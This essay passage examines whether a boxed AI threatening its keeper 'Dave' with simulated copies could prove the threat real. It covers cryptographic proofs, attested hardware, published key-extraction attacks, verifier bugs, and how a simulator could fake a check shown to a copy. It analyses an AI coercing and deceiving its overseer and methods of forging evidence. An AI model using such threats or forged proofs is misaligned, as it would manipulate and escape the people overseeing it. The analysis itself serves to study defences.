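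The same tolerance is too loose to support a claim about a person. The threatener could simulate Dave for slightly more than half of the five minutes and fill the rest with invented states. Or it could compute the parts of his brain that control speech and typing, and make up numbers for much of the rest. Either way, Dave would have no reason to think that anyone had lived through the claimed experiences.

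According to Song, reducing the tolerance to 10% takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. But no setting would protect Dave from a single false step. When σ is small, the same level of certainty requires about 73/σ samples per pool. To catch one false step in a trillion, the prover would need 73 trillion samples, far more than there are steps.

Song describes a false step of this kind, called prefix collapse, in which a cheat sets part of a language model's internal state to zero midway through the computation. Everything after that is trivial to compute and consistent with its input, so it passes the checks. In an example with 80 layers, Song estimates that the cheat could avoid 92% of the work on the earlier text, while the system would count only about 4% of the computation as bad. FlashProve-Next doesn't try to prevent this attack, on the grounds that it is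 exotic and serves only to fool the checks. A bluffing threatener would have that very aim. It could start from an excellent model of Dave, wipe the simulated brain in one step, and then correctly simulate a dead brain for the remaining five minutes.

### Arbitrary programs

The language-model systems are fast because they use equations that their designers wrote for that kind of program. A zkVM, which accepts any program, is much slower. Gassmann and colleagues found that programs that run in milliseconds on an ordinary processor take seconds to hours in RISC Zero and SP1. The usual estimate, which the cryptographer Ron Rothblum takes from Thaler, is that producing a proof with one of the best zkVMs takes between 10,000 and a million times as much computation as running the program.

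Specialized provers can do far better. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) proves large batches of standard hash functions with less than 250 times the work of computing them. Rothblum gives about 170 times for SHA-256 and 245 for Keccak, two common hash functions, though the comparison leaves out the test machine's special hashing instructions. Flock works only on many runs of one fixed circuit. A brain simulation is somewhat similar, because it repeatedly applies the same few equations to billions of neurons. But Flock saves a lot of work by not having to check a shared memory, whereas neurons constantly send each other signals, and a threatener would have to prove that every signal reached the right place.

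The factor of 250 could be lower. Rothblum points to theoretical results showing that a prover can handle repeated computations of this type almost as fast as a computer can run them.

### Why a brain model may cost more than a language model

Scientific simulations mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. Finite fields have no rounding, so the prover needs extra equations to represent it. A zkVM has to carry out each floating-point operation as a series of integer instructions, which Gassmann and colleagues call "extremely costly".

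Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the operations, and parallel hardware doesn't always run them in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through one model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. So a prover has to settle on one exact version of the computation.

Most language-model provers avoid the problem by converting the model to integers, which changes it slightly. Solberg found that the integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but in a simulated brain, small differences could grow from one step to the next until the integer version did something the original simulation would not have done. Song instead keeps floating-point arithmetic and accepts any result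 within the expected rounding error. Over trillions of steps, that tolerance might let a threatener steer the simulation.

Language models also suit provers because they spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. With sumcheck, the prover's extra work grows only with the number of entries, which is three million for the two matrices and their product. A brain model with fixed connections could benefit too, since the prover could treat all the time steps together. But a real brain's connections change as the person learns. The closest equivalent among language models is fine-tuning, for which Xia and colleagues measured factors of 5,000 to 11,100, although with a different prover.

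A zkVM imitates a processor that does one thing at a time, but a real-time brain simulation would probably need thousands of processors working together. The threatener would have to split the simulation among many virtual machines and prove that they exchanged the right messages, or write its own equations, as the designers of language-model provers do.

### Five minutes of a simulated Dave

Suppose that one machine simulates Dave in real time, so that the five minutes before the threat take 300 seconds to run. Suppose also that the same machine produces the proof after the run, that it has enough memory, and that the cost of the proof is proportional to the length of the run. The time then depends only on the factor:

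| Proof time as a multiple of run time | Comparable case | Time to prove five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Sable, compared with fast conventional software | 7.5 hours |
| 250 | zkLLM with a long prompt; Flock on hash functions | 21 hours |
| 10,000 | lower end for zkVMs; fine-tuning | 35 days |
| 1,000,000 | upper end for zkVMs | 9.5 years |

The assumption about memory is generous. If the simulation updates a trillion numbers a thousand times a second, the trace of five minutes has 3 × 10¹⁷ entries, about 500,000 times as many as the largest trace Solberg reports. But a prover doesn't need to store the whole trace. Sable recomputes parts of it when needed, and a threatener could do the same from saved states. Rerunning the simulation once or twice adds little to a proof that already takes 250 times as much computation as the run.

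Even 21 hours is far too long if Dave is about to leave the room. The AI can't prepare the proof long in advance, because its copies of him are meant to live through what he has only just experienced. If he also demands that the program take in fresh random data, the AI can't begin that part of the run until he sends it.

More machines would shorten the wait without reducing the total work. Once the simulation's states exist, different machines can prove different stretches of the run, though they can't split up the run itself this way because each state depends on the one before. *NanoZK (2026)* makes the same point about language models, whose layers separate workers can prove in any order once the model has finished its computation. Flock is about eight times as fast on ten cores as on one, and Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work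 over several machines. At a factor of 250, 250 machines could prove five minutes of Dave's life in five minutes if the work divided perfectly. They could finish soon after the simulation did if they started on each stretch as soon as it was ready.

Armstrong's AI claims to run several million copies. With three million machines, one for each copy, it could stop the simulations and prove all the runs in the same 21 hours. Proving them all as fast as they happen would take another 750 million machines. But to prove a single copy's run in five minutes, the AI would need only 250 of the machines it already has. Even if proving a run took a million times as much computation as the run itself, it would need only a third of them. A threatener that can really simulate three million people therefore has enough hardware to prove that it ran at least one of the programs. The computation needed is a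 serious obstacle mainly for a threatener with only enough hardware for a copy or two, which might prefer a chip's signature because it takes far less computation.

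## How attested hardware could vouch for a simulation, and why its owner can cheat

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about the program loaded into it. Companies that rent machines in the cloud already use attestations to check that a remote machine is running their software, out of the cloud company's reach. Dave would use one to check that the threatener's machine is running what the threatener claims. Whether it should convince him depends largely on who can physically open the machine.

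### How a chip vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. In the main server versions, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, this area holds a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software can't access.

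*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how attestation works on AMD's chips. A small security processor sits on the same piece of silicon as the main cores, starts up before them and runs its own software. When the operator launches a virtual machine, the security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents to produce a measurement. It puts the measurement into a report and signs the report with a key derived from fuses set in the chip at the factory. AMD's certificates link that key to AMD. Dave checks the signatures from the report up to AMD, which shows that the report comes from a genuine AMD chip. He then compares the measurement with the hash of the program he expected.

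Intel's chain of signatures has an extra link. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that an Intel program, running in its own protected area, creates the key that signs the reports. A second Intel program signs that key with a key specific to the machine, and Intel issues a certificate for the machine's key.

An Intel report also has a 64-byte field that the program inside the virtual machine can fill with anything, and Dave can use it to check that the report is new. He sends the threatener a random number, the program copies it into the field, and the chip signs the whole report. An older report couldn't contain that number, so the chip must have signed this one after Dave sent the number.

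The field also helps when the threatener keeps its model of Dave secret. If the threatener loads the model directly, the measurement is the hash of a program Dave has never seen, so he has nothing to compare it with. The threatener could instead load a public program, a runner, whose code Dave or an expert he trusts can read. The runner takes the secret model as data and runs it for T steps. It then hashes Dave's random number together with the statement that a zkVM would prove about the run, and puts the result into the field. The chip attests that this runner produced the result, and Dave relies on the runner's code for the truth of the statement. If the runner takes in Dave's number before it starts the run, he also knows that the whole run took place after he asked.

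This works only if the runner has no bugs that the secret model could exploit, because whoever supplies the model has a strong motive to look for them. Asad and colleagues stress that attestation proves which code the operator loaded, not that the code is correct.

### Graphics processors

A simulated person would probably run on GPUs, as large AI models do. Nvidia's newer GPUs have a protected mode, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), they need a processor with a TEE to attest to anything. Dave would therefore receive one report from Intel's or AMD's chip about the virtual machine and another from Nvidia's about the GPU. The processor and GPU encrypt the traffic between them. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, left the GPU's memory and the fast links between GPUs unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both.

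Some gaps remain when a program needs several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines a Blackwell server in which a switch connects the GPUs. A customer can verify that each GPU is in protected mode, but can't yet get signed evidence about the software that manages the connections or about the switch's routing tables. Outsiders also have trouble checking Nvidia's design as a whole, because it is proprietary and very complex. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct much of it themselves in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

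### Why a threatener would want it

The protection need not slow computation much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same language models on the same eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. In well-configured runs, the protection slowed the models by 1 to 3%. Some standard software slowed by 30 to 40%, which they attribute to avoidable settings.

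Nearly all of the loss came from communication. Sending one command to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, while the arithmetic was almost unaffected. The loss was 10 to 13% when training a model on all eight GPUs, which have to exchange data constantly. That figure may better predict the loss for a brain simulation spread over several GPUs, where signals between neurons would cause similar traffic.

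On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two language models, so "near native speed" is a little generous as a general description. The slowdown hardly matters to the threatener. At a loss of 21.1%, five minutes of simulated Dave take about six minutes and twenty seconds, while a cryptographic proof might take about 21 hours.

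Dave has just as little work to do. Timings in Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) imply that checking an Intel report takes roughly 14 milliseconds, and a threatener with three million copies could attest to all of them with hardly any extra hardware.

An attestation also contains information that a cryptographic proof lacks. It comes from a particular processor with a unique identifier. If it includes Dave's random number, it also shows that the runner was in the protected area after he sent the number.

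Dave can also rely on someone other than the threatener. Intel, AMD and Nvidia have no stake in whether he opens the door, and they would lose a great deal of business if they signed false reports for a blackmailer. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. This trade is attractive to a threatener that nobody trusts.

### When the threatener owns the machine

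Chip makers designed TEEs for customers who rent machines from a cloud company. The design assumes that the company's software may be hostile but that its staff won't open the server and tamper with the hardware, as Asad and colleagues explain in AMD's case. That assumption is reasonable when the company is a large firm with thousands of other customers. In a simulation threat, however, the server may be in the hands of the threatener, who has a motive to forge the report and as much time as it likes to tamper with the hardware.

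Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 showed how little an owner needs to cheat. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the first, WireTap, on 30 September. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, they needed physical access to a server, less than $1,000 worth of equipment and under 45 minutes to extract a signing key. Intel's own verification software accepted the reports they forged with it.

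WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory. The second attack, which largely the same group disclosed on 28 October, works on current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that had Intel's highest trust rating. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such an attack at around $170,000. With an extracted key, they could sign any report they liked for a program running with no protection. The Ritual engineer mentions a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still got the highest rating.

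Nvidia's GPUs were no safer, because their attestation relies on the processor next to them. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running GPU work outside any protected area. They also extracted keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server chips.

A threatener with one server, cheap equipment and somebody to use it can therefore bluff without running a simulation or even having a model of Dave. It can sign a false report that the public runner has just completed five minutes of the secret model. Dave's random number doesn't prevent this, because the threatener can include it in the forged report.

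The more bluffers who could forge an attestation, the less an accepted one should raise Dave's credence that the run is real. Suppose he starts at 1 in 1,000, and that a threatener with a real run can always attest to it. If only one bluffer in a thousand could forge the report, accepting it should raise his credence to about one half. If half of them could, his credence should rise only to about 1 in 500. For threateners that own their machines, it seems more realistic to assume that about half of bluffers could forge the report, given what the attack costs and what these threateners claim to be able to do.

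### The makers' response

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that Intel's technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with the makers, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to protect against. The makers' position is defensible for a customer of a large cloud company, who has a contract, can go to court, and has armed guards between the server and most attackers. Dave has none of these protections, so for him the technology would have to protect against physical access, as Schneier says.

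No fix is close. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that updates cannot correct the faulty hardware in existing processors. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. An older Intel design for consumer machines resisted this class of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. AMD's firmware now runs a start-up check against one earlier kind of physical attack and includes the result in the attestation, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) points out that attackers have since found a way around such checks.

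That paper also presents its own software-only attack, which extracts the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues note that this makes forged reports possible on those chips. Dave could refuse attestations from Milan processors, but he can't avoid TEE.fail this way, because Chuang and colleagues found that it affected nearly every server TEE on the market.

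### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues accept that current chips can't resist someone who opens the server, so they try to show that nobody has had the chance to open it. An ordinary attestation shows what code a machine is running but not where the machine is. Flashbots, the company where several of them work, points out in its essay *Mind the Gap* that the attestation looks identical whether the machine is in a big data centre or a garage. The researchers propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties the attestation to a data centre that somebody else runs.

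The data centre's servers contain a second security chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records hashes of the software the server loads at startup. The data centre company issues a certificate for each TPM. In the stronger version of the protocol, the server has a signing key that works only if the TPM has recorded approved software, and the TPM certifies this key. The virtual machine puts the key's hash into its report, so the processor's signature covers it. Dave sends fresh random numbers, receives one signed report from the processor and another from the TPM side, and checks that the two reports match on the key and on the software measured in both.

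These checks stop a threatener from running the program on a server at home and forwarding the questions about location to a rented machine in a reputable data centre. That trick would defeat a simpler scheme, because each answer would be genuine even though they came from different machines. Under the new protocol, the home server's report contains the hash of the wrong key, and the right key can't leave the data centre.

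Rezabek and colleagues prove that their protocol is secure if the attacker can't forge hardware signatures. A threatener that has extracted a key from its own server can forge the processor's signature, and could put the hash of the data centre's key in a false report. Dave should therefore also check that the processor's identifier is on a list signed by the data centre. Sakurai explains that an extracted key would fail this check because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, which is not on the list.

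Intel has a scheme of this second kind. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. AMD can certify keys for cloud companies that register with it, which likewise shows whose machine signed a report. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation sign such a list for Intel, AMD or Arm chips and adds about 5 milliseconds to the check on an Intel machine.

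All of these schemes need a company willing to vouch for its machines, and many providers were not doing so when the Ritual engineer compared them. Microsoft signed a statement that a virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google did not do this for its ordinary protected virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on it, and smaller hosting firms offered nothing. The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends human witnesses to confirm where individual machines are, which is slow if the threatener has millions of them.

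The skeptic also has to trust the company that runs the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues treat it as a disinterested third party, arguing that it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That argument is fairly convincing for ordinary customers, but less so if the threatener is the data centre's owner, its government or an AI that can offer it an unusually large bribe. In *Mind the Gap*, a short paper, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that the guarantee reflects only a single moment. A dishonest operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building, and it would keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expired or somebody corrected the inventory.

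For a simulation threat, Proof of Cloud works only if the threatener rents its machines from a company that Dave trusts. A threatener with its own secret data centre can't use it, and one with a famous data centre would be vouching for itself. Renting also lets the company stop the simulation, because a TEE can't force its host to keep running a program. Encryption keeps the company from seeing that the program is a model of Dave, but a respectable company that heard about the threat might well switch the machine off.

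Armstrong's confined AI may be the threatener best placed to offer a believable attestation. It can't physically reach the chip, and if the laboratory owns the server and keeps it locked up, Dave has good reason to think that nobody has tampered with it. The laboratory is then the trusted third party, and because Dave works there, he can also find the server and unplug it.

### The two routes compared

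A threatener with enough hardware could give Dave an attestation immediately and a cryptographic proof of the same run the next day. The attestation would supply evidence about when and where the run took place, which the proof lacks. If Dave later learned that someone had stolen the chip's key, he could no longer rely on the attestation, but the proof would still be valid.

| | Cryptographic proof | Attested hardware |
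|---|---|---|
| What the skeptic has to assume | Nobody can break the cryptography, and the checking software is correct | The chip maker is honest, its design is sound, and nobody has extracted the chip's key; in practice, that a trusted party keeps the machine |
| Extra computation | About 20 to 350 times the run for language models, 10,000 times or more for arbitrary programs | 1 to 3% at best, 10 to 40% in less favourable cases |
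| Evidence about time | None by itself; if the program takes in the skeptic's random number, the rest of the run came after it | If the report contains the skeptic's random number, the chip signed it after receiving the number |
| Evidence about place | None | The individual processor; the data centre only if its owner vouches for the machine |

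## Whether the skeptic can rely on the check

Even with a cryptographic proof, Dave relies on the checking software and the mathematics behind it, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers found serious faults in both. He also assumes that he is running the check in the real world. Most users of these proof systems never have to question that assumption, but the target of a simulation threat does.

### Accepted proofs of false statements

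To put a proof into a single file, the threatener computes the challenges itself by hashing its own messages. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that become unsafe when a hash function replaces the verifier's random choices, but those protocols had been designed to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard system based on the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Whatever hash function the system uses, they can construct a program and a proof that makes the verifier accept a false statement about the program's output.

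The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the idea in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* with an imaginary proof system whose one weakness is that a cheat succeeds whenever the challenge equals the program's true output. This hardly matters in a conversation, because the verifier picks the challenge at random after the cheat has committed to everything. With 256-bit challenges, the cheat's chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. If a hash function generates the challenge instead, the cheat can work it out in advance, but can't write it into the program, because the program is part of what gets hashed and changing it would change the challenge.

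A cheat can get around this with a program that contains the hash function and computes the challenge itself, from the same inputs that the verifier will use. The program's true output is then the challenge, and the cheat can claim that it was something else. Green's example is a program that can never output the word "BANANAS", yet in the imaginary system a cheat can prove that it did.

Khovratovich and colleagues also show that for any program and any output, they can write a second program that behaves identically to the first and for which they can "prove" that output, whether or not it is correct. So whether such a proof can be trusted may depend on how the program is written, not only on what it does. A customer who wants a proof about a public program can read the program and ask why it contains a copy of the verifier's hash function. Dave can't, because his threatener writes its own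 program and keeps it secret.

The attack applies to only one family of protocols, though, and it works by tailoring the circuit, the fixed network of additions and multiplications that the proof is about. In a zkVM, the circuit is a public processor that the threatener didn't design, and the secret program is only data for it. That rules out the most direct form of the attack, although some program might still achieve something similar. Dave can also avoid the problem entirely by choosing the challenges himself, because, as Green points out, the attack depends on predicting them. He would need 5,120 coin tosses for a conversation, which may be worth the trouble.

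### Mistakes in the software

Programming mistakes have been a more common problem. *Unfaithful Claims* (March 2026) describes how the security company OtterSec got six proof systems to accept false claims. The developers of all six (Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64) had made the same mistake. They produced the challenges from a hash that omitted some value the verifier uses, so a prover could choose that value after seeing the challenges.

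A small example shows why this is fatal. The polynomial 7X + 1, again modulo 97, has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 9. To save space, a prover often sends only the constant term c, and the verifier computes the other coefficient from the claimed sum S as S − 2c. Suppose the hash covers c but not S.

A cheat sends the false constant term 2, hashes it, and gets, say, the challenge 5. The verifier will compute 2 + 5 × (S − 4) and compare the result with 36, the true value of the polynomial at X = 5. So the cheat solves 2 + 5 × (S − 4) = 36 modulo 97, gets S = 69, and claims that this is the sum. The verifier accepts. If the hash had covered S, changing the claimed sum would have changed the challenge.

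With this cheat, a threatener can't choose which false sum it proves, but real systems often leave enough values free to make that choice possible. OtterSec gave readers the exercise of forging a proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A threatener could have used the same flaw to forge a proof that its program typed any message the threatener wanted.

The developers have since repaired all six systems. OtterSec says that each repair took one or two lines of code. Four teams needed less than a week, while Ceno's took about four months. OtterSec also explains convincingly why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the exchange between prover and verifier and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In a system with many components, the programmer of each component may assume that another one handles the hashing. Hashing takes time, so programmers are under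 pressure to leave data out. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake, because they use an honest prover.

A professional audit may not be enough. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports another case of a value missing from the hash, in software that protects about $400 million of users' assets. Outside auditors had examined the software in July 2025, and its makers had machine-checked parts of it. But somebody introduced the flaw later, in June 2026, while reorganizing the code. An AI system built by Sun's company, working unsupervised from a general prompt, found the flaw and forged a proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted. The makers then fixed the flaw. Only an authorized prover could have exploited it, so no assets were at risk.

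An audit thus covers one version of the software, and Dave would have to make sure he is running that version. The larger worry is that an AI found the flaw by itself, because a threatener that is a capable AI could also search for such flaws and would have no reason to report them.

### Machine-checked verifiers and second opinions

The most thorough remedy is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the software does what it should. Succinct, the company behind the zkVM SP1, announced in October 2025 that it and the security firm Nethermind had used the proof language Lean to do this for 62 of the processor's instructions.

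In 2026, a standard test suite revealed a flaw in SP1. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that one jump instruction should set the last bit of the address it computes to zero, but SP1 omitted this step. If a program relied on the step, SP1 couldn't produce a proof of its run. The flaw therefore affected completeness, not soundness. It could have stopped an honest threatener from proving a genuine run, but it would not have helped a bluffer. Succinct has since reported a fix.

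Gunton's findings about the machine-checked proofs matter more to Dave. Only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete, correct proofs. The theorem about one instruction assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, and anything follows from a contradiction. Six proofs about reading from memory were unfinished, and four of those compared SP1 with the wrong specification. Three instructions had no theorem. The theorem about the faulty jump assumed that the problematic case never arose. Gunton doesn't report that any of these gaps led to a forged proof, and the instruction whose theorem contained the contradiction turned out to be correct.

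Even the complete theorems cover only one instruction at a time, and they assume that the steps fit together and that the memory works properly. A flaw in the memory check of RISC Zero, the other widely used zkVM, let a dishonest prover invent what a program had read from memory. A bluffer could have used it to feed made-up data into a program that was otherwise running correctly. According to zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*, the developers fixed the flaw in a later version.

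zkSecurity's own tool runs the same program on several zkVMs and on a trusted imitation of the processor, and reports any disagreement. It can also corrupt a run on purpose to see whether the verifier notices. So far it has reproduced the RISC Zero flaw and found seven new bugs, none of which lets a prover forge anything. zkSecurity also describes a project of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain Ethereum, that hopes to produce bug-free zkVMs by 2027.

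Without waiting for that, Dave could ask for proofs of the same run in several proof systems built by different teams, so that a bluffer would need a flaw in each. Suppose he starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the run is real, and one bluffer in ten could forge a proof in any given system. One accepted proof raises his credence to about 1 in 100. Accepted proofs in three systems raise it to about one half, if a bluffer's chances of forging them are independent.

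OtterSec found the same mistake in six systems, which suggests that the systems' flaws often aren't independent. If one bluffer in a hundred knows a flaw that all the systems share, Dave's credence in the threatener's claim can't rise above about 1 in 11, however many systems he adds. To get past that limit, he would need systems built on really different principles, or a fully verified verifier.

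### Attacks on the cryptography itself

Even flawless software is useless if someone can break the mathematics it depends on. In December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned people to treat BN254 as insecure. BN254 is an elliptic curve that many zero-knowledge systems use to make commitments and proofs very short. According to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026), the danger comes from today's computers, though Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

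White notes in *Assume it's cooked* that the researchers didn't explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. One of them, Justin Drake, saw a "material chance" that someone could use a single forged proof to empty Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency privacy service that held about $491 million at the time. White's account doesn't mention AI, but a few days earlier EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) had reported Drake's view that AI could soon expose weaknesses in this kind of cryptography.

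AI has begun to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects any system in use. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that in November the Chinese company MiniMax published more AI-discovered attacks on experimental schemes.

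In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in published constructions, and they broke eight. One was a commitment scheme that let anybody open a commitment to any message, so it did not bind the owner to a particular one. In all eight cases, the agents broke the construction without solving the hard mathematical problem it was based on.

The hash functions have held up better. Poseidon, designed for zero-knowledge proofs, has attracted the most attention. A common version of it scrambles its input in 31 rounds. Bhati, Tariq and Ashur (2026), in *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction*, can attack 28 of them, but only after removing three of the four rounds at the start, which are among the strongest. With two of the four removed, they reach 20 rounds. Sanso and Vitto (2026), in *Top Gun*, write that the recommended versions remain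 intact. Anthropic's model made only limited progress against Poseidon and the older SHA-1, according to Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research*.

Dave should therefore refuse a proof that relies on BN254. He has much less reason to refuse one that relies only on a standard hash function, such as a proof with Merkle-tree commitments. But he knows only the published attacks, and a threatener that can simulate millions of people may know others.

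### A prover cleverer than the verifier

When Armstrong's story appeared on a forum in 2010, readers discussed whether the AI could prove that it would carry out its threat. One doubted that most humans could understand such a proof, and asked how those who did could know that it didn't contain a deliberate flaw too subtle for them to find. Another thought that, however convincing a proof of the copies' existence might be, it was far more likely that the AI had outsmarted its keeper.

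This is a good objection to any proof that Dave has to follow and find persuasive. A superhuman AI could write a thousand pages of reasoning with an error that no human would spot. But Dave doesn't have to follow an argument to check a cryptographic proof. In the sumcheck example, he only had to add two numbers, compare the result with a claim and pick a number at random. The 2% limit on the liar's chance of fooling him covers every polynomial it could send, including any that only a superhuman AI would think of.

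Some proof systems are reliable however intelligent the prover is. *Succinct Zero-knowledge Proofs from One-way Functions* (Florentz-Konopnicki and Rothblum, 2026) studies zero-knowledge proofs in which even a prover with unlimited computing power can't get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Dave could rely on such a proof without being able to out-argue the threatener, but he would still have to assume that the threatener can't break the hash function. Otherwise it could find a useless program with the right fingerprint and output, and prove a true statement about that program.

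Dave needs a verifier that he chose himself, without the threatener's advice and preferably before the threat arrived. The verifier can be small and public even if the threatener's software is enormous and secret, so several experts can read it, or write their own versions and compare the results. If the laboratory that owns Armstrong's AI had let it write or review the checking software, the check would be no more reliable than the AI's word.

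Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a similar arrangement for AI answers that people can't judge for themselves. The AI delivers a machine-checkable proof with its answer, and the user has independent programs check it. Their examples include tax calculations and rules for self-driving cars. They leave out of scope whether the specification is correct and whether the inputs are authentic, and a cleverer opponent could still mislead Dave on either point. For example, it might call its program "Dave" and correctly prove that the program ran, even if the program didn't simulate him.

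A short list of things to trust remains:

- The statement means what Dave thinks it means.
- The verifier correctly implements a sound protocol, and the compiler has translated it correctly.
- The hash function is as strong as cryptographers believe.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the verifier, including its screen. A proof file is data from an enemy, and a badly written verifier might let it take over the machine.
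- The threatener can't foresee Dave's coin tosses, if he chooses the challenges himself.

These assumptions are much more modest than "the AI is honest", and Dave can get help checking all but the last two. No expert can vouch for a computer and a coin that exist only inside a simulation.

### A verifier inside the simulation

Soundness limits what a prover can achieve against a verifier that follows the rules and asks random questions the prover can't foresee. If Dave is a copy, neither condition is guaranteed. The threatener simulates his coin, so it can decide how the coin will land before it sends its first message. It also simulates his laptop, so it can make the screen show "accepted" whatever the software does.

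Doing the check by hand wouldn't protect him. In the sumcheck example, the true sum was 9 and Dave's first challenge was 5. A threatener that knows about the 5 in advance can claim that the sum is 10 and send the polynomial 50X + 77. Its values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 127, which add up to 204, or 10 modulo 97. Its value at X = 5 is 327, or 36 modulo 97, the same as the true polynomial's. From then on the threatener can answer honestly, and the copy will accept the false sum even though it has done every step of the check correctly.

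The definition of zero knowledge relies on something very similar, an algorithm called a simulator that produces convincing transcripts without the secret. This doesn't contradict soundness, because the simulator can do things a real prover can't. It can choose the questions before it writes the answers, or rewind the verifier and try again when it gets a question it can't answer.

The simulator can usually produce convincing transcripts for false statements too. If its transcripts convinced the verifier only when the statement was true, anyone could run the simulator and the verifier together to find out which statements are true, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for the interesting statements. A threatener has the simulator's powers over a copy of Dave, since it can restore him to the state he was in before he asked his question, with no memory of what followed. So zero knowledge,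 which protects the threatener's secret from the real Dave, also means there is an efficient way to deceive a simulated one.

It might seem to follow that an accepted proof is worthless to anyone who could be a copy. That would be going too far. Grant for the moment that the program in the statement really is a model of Dave, so that the statement can be true only if a simulation of him has run. There are then two cases:

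1. No simulation of Dave has ever run. Then he is the original, his coin and his laptop are real, and a false proof fails except with a tiny probability.
2. A simulation of him has run. Then he may be the original, in which case the proof is as good as ever. Or he may be a copy, who can be sure of nothing on his screen but is himself an example of a simulation.

So if Dave sees the verifier accept the proof, he can conclude that some simulation of him has run, even though he doesn't know whether he is the original or a simulation. In practice, the "tiny probability" of error has to include flaws in the software and the cryptography. Only the original can be wrong about this, because a simulated Dave's own existence makes the conclusion true, even if the threatener has faked everything he sees.

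The conclusion doesn't extend to the number of copies. Suppose the threatener claims to have run three million copies and sends three million proofs, but has run only k copies and rigged the check for each of them. The original sees some proofs fail, while all k copies see every proof succeed. By Elga's principle, Dave's credence in being a copy is k/(k + 1) before the check, which is also his chance of seeing the false claim succeed. That chance is practically zero if there are no copies, one half if there is one, and nine tenths if there are nine. If the claim is true, he is certain to see it succeed.

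An accepted proof therefore practically rules out there being no copies. But it favours three million copies over one by only a factor of two, and over nine by a factor of 10/9. For someone who already knew he was a copy, it wouldn't favour any number over another, because he would see the same thing in each case. Dave can't take much comfort from this, because if the claim is false and he has seen the proof accepted, he must be one of the copies (or the victim of a flaw in the system).

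A failed check would give Dave more reason to think he isn't a copy, because this threatener never shows copies a failed check. It wouldn't be conclusive, though, because another threatener might simulate a failed check to find out how Dave would react.

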